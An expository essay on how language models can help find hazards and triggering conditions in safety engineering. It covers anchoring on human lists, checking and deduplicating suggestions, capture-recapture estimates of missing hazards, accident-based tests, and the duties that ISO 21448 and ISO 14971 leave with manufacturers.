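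The trial by Everett and colleagues measured this effect in medicine. They told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases where it had received those answers, its own analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% for matching cases where it had not seen a doctor's answers. The doctors' answers therefore influenced the model despite the instruction. However, they designed the system to offer five diagnoses, so even a complete match could leave room for two new ones.

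An engineer can avoid this by running the model twice. In the first run, the model receives only the system description, so it cannot anchor on the engineer's list. The engineer saves the output unread until the human analysis is complete. In the second run, the model receives the human list and looks for gaps in it. By Siddique's human-first formula, removing the list's influence on the model (r = 0) would raise the result from 89.8% to 91.8%. The gain is small in his example because one analyst already finds 85% of the hazards. The first run can still repeat omissions in the system description.

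## Checking suggestions and estimating what is still missing

Someone has to decide what to do with the model's suggestions, whether the engineer or the model goes first. Suppose a model proposes "heavy snow at night" as a triggering condition for a car with automatic emergency braking. Before adding it to the list, an engineer needs to know whether it is precise enough to test, whether it could cause harm, whether this car could encounter it, whether it is already on the list, and whether it matters enough to act on. A suggestion can pass some of these checks and fail others. In the aircraft-brake study, markers accepted satellite scenarios that were clear and physically possible but unrelated to brakes.

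### Heavy snow in numbers

Two engineers could both test "heavy snow" and get opposite results because they pictured different weather. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) defines the condition in numbers for a commercial program that plans driving tests. Drawing on a British standard, the paper sets visibility to at most 500 metres and light to between 1 and 2,000 lux. It also applies a reduction factor of 0.8 to road friction. At night the light is below 1 lux. When two conditions limit the same quantity, the program uses the stricter limit.

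Even these numbers are ambiguous. If the factor means that 80% of the friction remains, the braking formula given earlier for a mobile robot gives a minimum distance of about 46 metres at 50 km/h, compared with 40 metres on a dry road. If it means that friction falls by 80%, the distance is about 141 metres. The visibility limit includes both 450 metres, which would hardly affect emergency braking in a town, and 20 metres, which certainly would.

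An engineer can write such a definition quickly when a standard supplies the values. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues postponed work on conditions that no standard covers, which probably include many of the unusual conditions that a team most wants a model to find.

Software can check for vague wording using almost none of the reviewers' time, but it checks only the wording. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues' STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* rejects safety constraints that contain words such as "adequate" or "timely". Its instructions recommend a form like "issue a warning within 200ms". A constraint in that form is testable, but the driver may need the warning within 100ms.

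### Could it happen, and could it happen here?

The causal chain in the snow suggestion is easy to follow, because snow weakens the braking just as heavy rain did in the earlier robot example. Many suggestions are harder to judge, and researchers often use a second language model as the judge. SAFARI's judge ranked answers much as engineers did, though it may have given them lower scores.

Tetteh and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they checked which of 29 principles, such as considering interactions between components, were reflected in STPA analyses. A keyword scanner searched the analyses for set phrases, and GPT-4o judged the same analyses. Over 270 judgements, the two methods agreed with a kappa of only 0.39. The researchers call this moderate, but on a widely used scale it is "fair", one category lower. Across five sets of analyses, the scanner found 12 or 13 of the 21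 general principles each time, while GPT-4o found between 5 and all 21.

The low kappa doesn't show whether the scanner or the judge model was wrong, because no safety engineer scored the same analyses. The scanner misses paraphrases, and judge models sometimes invent evidence. The task was also easier than judging causes, since the judge only had to recognise a topic, not decide whether a chain of events was physically possible. A model judge is therefore better suited to sorting suggestions for an engineer than to rejecting any before the engineer reads them.

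Experts can rate suggestions without knowing who wrote them if someone mixes the model's suggestions with colleagues' and rewrites them all in one style. This removes prejudice for or against the model, but experts may still disagree with each other. The two reviewers of the 171 objections to assurance cases reached a kappa of 0.44 at best. Rating 200 suggestions at five minutes each would take two experts about 33 hours in total.

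A test can settle some of these disagreements. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues call a condition a potential triggering condition until a test shows its effect. They compare the system's performance under the condition with its normal performance, then vary the condition's values to find where the effect matters. In simulation, this works only for effects that the simulator models.

The next question is whether the condition can occur when this system is used. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and proposed ways to evaluate such models for medical devices. They recommend having experts record whether a product's own documents directly support, partly support, do not support or contradict a suggestion. For the snow example, the documents would include descriptions of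 the car's operational design domain and of the weather where it is sold.

A lack of support in the documents is a weak reason to reject a suggestion, because the documents may omit the same thing the team did. A clean operating record is also limited evidence. If a fleet completes 1,000 comparable trips without a problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 trips at the usual 95% confidence level, which is much too high to ignore for a rare and deadly condition.

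### Is it already on the list?

An engineer comparing two hazard lists will find entries that are neither clearly the same nor clearly different. In Caseley and colleagues' example from the two defence contractors, one hazard log had "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other had "High audible noise level". The auditor treated these as equivalent, although the second could also mean that the enemy might hear the vehicle. One contractor also listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, where the other had only "Human error". Most comparisons took an experienced engineer very little time, but groups like this one were the most difficult.

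Tetteh and colleagues used software to compare lists from different models. It removes common words such as "to", then divides the number of distinct words two items share by the total number of distinct words across both. A score above 0.4 can count as a match. The two noise hazards share one word out of six and score 0.17, so the software would count them as different. "Outlet valve fails open" and "outlet valve fails closed" share three words out of five and score 0.6, so the software could match these opposite failures.

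The researchers also matched the items with a program that compares their meaning:

| Type of item | Matched by shared words | Matched by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
| Safety constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% |

The researchers conclude that word matching undercounted equivalent items by 43 to 61 percentage points. This is probably an overestimate, because they required a similarity of only 0.5 to count two items as matching in meaning. In the metaphor experiment, many pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, although scores from different programs are not strictly comparable. The researchers treat the right-hand column as an upper bound. The true overlap is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two columns.

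Wrongly matching two items is worse than missing a match. A missed match wastes a minute of an engineer's time on a duplicate, but if the software wrongly matches two items and deletes one, the team may lose a new hazard that no one has read. It is safer to have the software show likely duplicates side by side and let an engineer decide.

Sometimes a reviewer should merge a suggestion with an existing entry but keep a detail from it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues use the example of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug through a tube. A model suggests that a late alarm for a blocked tube could leave a patient with too little of the drug. The list already includes a blocked tube, so the reviewer merges the two entries but records the late alarm as a new cause. A study would miss this contribution if it counted only new hazards, and would exaggerate it if it counted every new sentence.

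Running the model again doesn't reliably separate good new items from bad ones. Snyk (2026), a software security company, had Claude search the same code for vulnerabilities five times with the same prompt. Findings that matched the company's reference list were stable across runs, but of the 161 findings outside the list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. The list came from the company's own scanner, so an unmatched finding could still be a real vulnerability. Keeping only the findings that appeared in every run would discard most of the errors and perhaps most of the discoveries.

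### Is it worth acting on?

A suggestion can be precise, real and new but too minor to justify a change. Engineers usually decide this by rating severity and likelihood, and they often disagree. Caseley and colleagues report that the two defence contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards both had listed. Seven differed by one grade, three by two grades and two by three grades, the gap between negligible and catastrophic. Some of the differences were legitimate. For instance, one contractor's design used more toxic materials, which made the same hazard worse.

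Precise wording makes a hazard's severity easier to rate. AIChE's advice on common misses gives the example of a vessel of flammable material that repeatedly reaches 1.3 times its maximum allowable working pressure. The expected result is a small leak and fire, and perhaps a minor injury, so a medium severity rating is appropriate. If the entry said only "overpressure", the team could not tell whether to expect a leaking seal or a burst vessel.

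Models' own ratings are a poor way to shorten this work. In the studies described earlier, the models rated many automotive hazards too low, and they agreed with experts on which radiotherapy failures were riskier only slightly more often than chance.

The order of the checks affects the total time more than any single rating does. Nair and colleagues collected 190 suggestions, of which 67 were duplicates. If checking for a duplicate took one minute and a full assessment took 15, assessing all 190 would take about 48 hours, while removing the duplicates first would cut the total to about 34. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want evaluations to report the time experts spend accepting, rejecting, editing, merging and splitting suggestions. They would not call a tool successful if it only produced more hazards.

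### A table with no empty cells

Engineers can run these checks only on suggestions that someone has made. Tetteh and colleagues tried to guarantee that a model leaves nothing out. In their tool, the model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. It cannot skip late braking, for example, because the program has already created a slot for it.

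A full table is complete only for the control structure that the model drew, and different models drew very different ones. For the same automatic emergency brake, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 152 unsafe control actions over three runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash 112, DeepSeek-V3 63 and Llama 3.3 53. At four slots per command, Claude considered about 38 commands and Llama about 13. Each model filled in its own table, so a full table is no evidence that a shorter list is complete. The longer lists may also divide the same commands more finely, so they don't necessarily cover more.

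When the tool analyzed itself, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 39 commands, which gave 156 slots, and marked none of the slots as not applicable. The researchers report this as part of a complete chain from losses to constraints, and acknowledge that the program guarantees much of that completeness. But the program allowed the model to reject slots, and it would be surprising if all 156 made sense. In STPA, a wrong duration is relevant only to commands that last for some time. The tool's command to email the finished report does not seem to be one of these.

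The analysts of the lane-centring system judged that 40 of their 153 malfunctions could not lead to a hazard. At the same rate, about 41 of the 156 slots would have been harmless. The systems are too different for this to be a real estimate, but it shows why a total of zero is suspicious. The zero doesn't prove that any particular item is wrong, but this run contains no evidence that the model can recognise a harmless case, so an expert would have to check all 156.

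Other models seem to have rejected more. The tool writes one constraint for each slot that applies, so the number of missing constraints suggests how many slots a model rejected or failed to fill:

| Model | Slots | Constraints | Slots without a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 25 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 38 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 241 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 125 | 2% |

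The models that produced the longest lists also rejected the fewest slots. They may be better at finding real hazards, or more likely to invent hazards to fill the slots. Researchers could test this by including some slots that experts have already judged inapplicable and counting how many the model fills.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Even after an engineer has checked every suggestion and merged the duplicates, the list may still be incomplete. The engineer might try to estimate how much is missing by comparing two lists of hazards for the same system, using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

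For hazards, the first list supplies the marks and the second list is the new catch:

estimated total = (items on the first list × items on the second list) / items on both

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive this formula by assuming that the two inspectors' findings are independent. The number of items that both missed is then the number only the first found, times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found. In the invented system with 100 hazards, where the team finds 80 and the model finds 60, the method gives these results:

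| | Independent misses | Related misses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 48 | 57 |
| Found by the team only | 32 | 23 |
| Found by the model only | 12 | 3 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 8 | 1 |
| Actual number missed by both | 8 | 17 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 84 |

The estimate is exactly right when the misses are independent, but when they are related it comes out at one hazard missing from the combined list of 83, although 17 are missing. A shared blind spot increases the overlap between the lists, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate, so the engineer would be most reassured when the most work remains.

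Caseley and colleagues applied the method to the two defence contractors. At the end of the competition, the contractors' logs had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 46.9. The logs together contained 46, so about one hazard seemed to be missing. Halfway through, the contractors had found 64 hazards and the estimated total was 83.6. Without the optional features, they had found 56 and the estimate was 67.5. The final estimate may be accurate, but both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may have missed the same hazards. Caseley and colleagues warn that the estimate is biased if some hazards are easier to find than others.

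They also report that HAZOP found 89% of the relevant hazards identified in Suokas's experiments. The 71% mentioned earlier, for hazards in accident reports, shows that an outside check can give a different result. The two figures cover different sets of hazards, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to what the analysts missed.

### Thirty years of counting software faults

Software researchers have much more experience with this method. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspection to 1992. Inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults remain. Each inspector corresponds to a safety team or a model that has produced its own hazard list.

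Capture-recapture estimates are often too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) attributes this to assumptions that software work does not fully meet, and reports better estimates after a correction based on past experience. A company with one team and one model has only two inspectors. In *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from actual inspections, no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimates were substantial.

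El Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about two inspectors, but they judged the estimate by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting the document again. They simulated inspections in 48 settings, varying the inspectors' ability, the difficulty of the faults and the share of difficult ones. The best version of the estimate led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. An estimate can be well below the true number of faults and still correctly show that a document needs another inspection.

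That best version, from the statistician Chapman, corrects for small numbers and allows one inspector to be better than the other. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. In the example where the inspectors' misses are related, it gives 81 × 61 / 58 − 1, or 84.2, almost the same as before. The correction cannot help here because the error comes from the inspectors' shared blind spot, not from short lists.

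Invalid suggestions, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links between parts of a computer-checked mathematical text, shows algebraically that the estimate is twice the true total when one list is complete and correct and half the items on the other are false. In the hazard example, a model that adds 60 false items to its 60 real ones raises the estimate from 100 to 200 in the case of independent misses.

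The two errors can cancel out. When the misses are related, 11 false items would raise the estimate from 84 to 99.6, almost exactly the true total. Removing those false items would then make the estimate less accurate, even though it would improve the list.

The choice of matching method makes the estimated total even less certain. Suppose two models each list 100 valid unsafe control actions. At the match rates Tetteh and colleagues found, about 22 would match by shared words and 75 by meaning, which imply totals of about 455 and 133 respectively. A team should therefore estimate a total only after experts have removed invalid items and checked the matches. Because the result is still a likely minimum, a high estimate can justify more searching, but the team shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low.

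Two lists alone are not enough to determine how closely their omissions are related, because nobody can count the items missing from both. Evidence from outside the lists, such as later records, can help. If those records contain 30 distinct hazards and the combined list includes 21 of them, the list covered 70% of the recorded hazards, however much its two sources overlap.

### Accidents the model has not read about

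A model can be tested on accidents that happened after its training data ended. Researchers would give the model a description of the system from before the accident, ask for hazards and triggering conditions, and check whether the list includes what went wrong. In related work long before language models, Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* examined how complete a risk analysis was during the construction and operation of a chemical plant.

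The main danger is leakage, in which the answer reaches the model before the test. The fatal crash in Tempe would be a useless test case today, because many texts about it mention that the software did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians. Even if an accident is recent, the model may have been trained further since then or be able to search the web. Researchers would have to turn off web search and record the exact model version.

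Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend non-public or newly written cases for the same reason. They acknowledge that the training text may still contain related material. If a new accident closely resembles an old one, a correct answer shows that the model can apply a known lesson. That is useful to an engineer but isn't evidence that the model can foresee something new.

Leakage can also happen through the system description. Someone who has read the accident report may add a detail that seemed unimportant before the accident, such as a path across the middle of the road that invites people to cross. Using only documents dated before the accident avoids this. The self-analysis by Tetteh and colleagues shows that the prompt needs the same care. They report that two Claude models derived all eight of the tool's governance rules by analysing its design. They repeated this with a code-review tool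 whose description never mentioned version tracking or malicious instructions.

However, the prompt in both tests already contained the eight rules, and for seven of them it told the model to raise a matching unsafe control action. The models evidently recognised where the rules were relevant, since the same rules almost never came up in an analysis of an emergency brake. But the tests don't show that the models would have found the rules themselves. Three runs without any rules in the prompt provide better evidence. In those runs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered an average of 4.7 of the eight rules, according to the keyword scanner.

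A fair accident test would also limit the length of the list. A model that writes 5,000 conditions will probably include the one that mattered, but no team could check them all. Researchers could set a limit of, say, 100 items and give a human team the same description and limit. They would also need many accidents, because if a model anticipated 12 out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. Accidents are not a random sample of hazards, so a good score would still leave doubt about whether the model can anticipate hazards that have not yet caused harm.

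### Failures that the listed conditions don't explain

Engineers can look for missing conditions without waiting for accidents, because an automated car makes many small, harmless mistakes that can reveal them. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a method for this at the car-parts maker Bosch. They applied it to a laser-based system that detects other vehicles and sometimes overlooks one.

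Two experts first listed conditions that might cause a miss, including objects that block the view, reflections, weather, and vehicles only partly in view. The researchers arranged these in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. They calculated the probabilities from 80% of the recorded data. The tables show, for example, how often the system misses a largely hidden vehicle compared with one in full view.

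They then looked for surprises in the remaining 20%. The method treats an outcome as surprising if no more than about 5% of the outcomes in the first part of the data were as improbable. It flags a scene if more than 5% of its outcomes are surprising. A scene where the system misses several vehicles in plain view would stand out, because nothing on the experts' list explains the misses. On average, the method flagged 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine by eye.

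In the run with the most flagged scenes, the experts examined 62 and saw a possible new condition in 33. Their ideas included dense traffic, unusual vehicle sizes and cars loaded on a trailer. Eight scenes had errors in the human labels, so the apparent miss might not have been a fault in the system at all. The researchers added some of the proposed conditions to the network, recalculated the probabilities and counted the flagged scenes again:

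| Change to the network | Flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density as a cause of missed vehicles | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density as a cause of blocked views | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density as a cause of reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) as a cause of missed vehicles | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road as a cause of missed vehicles | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
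| Partly visible vehicles removed as a cause of missed vehicles | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density explained many of the surprising misses, but vehicle activity did not. The experts had found both explanations plausible, so their opinion alone could not have separated them so clearly. The result for road type was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads.

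The method cannot find a condition that never occurs in the recordings, and it may overlook one that is already common in the data used for the probabilities. Testing an idea also requires labels, and Adee and colleagues could not test the trailer idea because nobody had labelled vehicles on trailers. They add that dense traffic might only accompany the real cause, and that even many rounds of testing would not prove the list complete.

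Human experts supplied the new ideas, but a language model's suggestions could go through the same test. To check "heavy snow at night", an engineer would label the recordings for snow and darkness, add both to the network and see whether fewer failures remained unexplained. This tests the suggestion against the car's mistakes, so the result doesn't depend on the opinion of the engineer or a second model. Engineers could also show a language model the flagged scenes and have it propose explanations, though it might produce the same obvious ones as the experts.

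### Who answers for the list

Existing standards deal with gaps in a hazard list mainly by giving the manufacturer continuing duties. Adee and colleagues note that ISO 21448 lists scenario factors as a starting point but does not present the list as exhaustive, and that it gives no concrete method for identifying new triggering conditions. A developer who adds a model's suggestions to that list still has to argue that the search was good enough.

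ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, choose and verify protective measures, and assess the remaining risk. Gangopadhyay and colleagues argue that a language model's output cannot count as an independent safety assessment under this standard. In their proposal, the model prepares candidate entries linked to supporting documents. Qualified experts then decide on each entry and record their reasons for important decisions, including why they rejected a hazard.

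Tetteh and colleagues built similar limits into their tool. Its output must never include a claim that an analysis complies with a standard, and must mark every cited standard for an engineer to verify. The tool also blocks the PDF and email versions of a report until automatic checks find no errors or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them. In the self-analysis, 118 of the 156 constraints cited a verifiable reference and 38 cited none. A verifiable reference shows only that the document exists, so an engineer must still read it to check whether it supports the constraint.

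ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to use information from production and from devices already in use. If a hospital reports a harm that is missing from the list, the manufacturer has to deal with it, whether the original list came from a workshop or a model.
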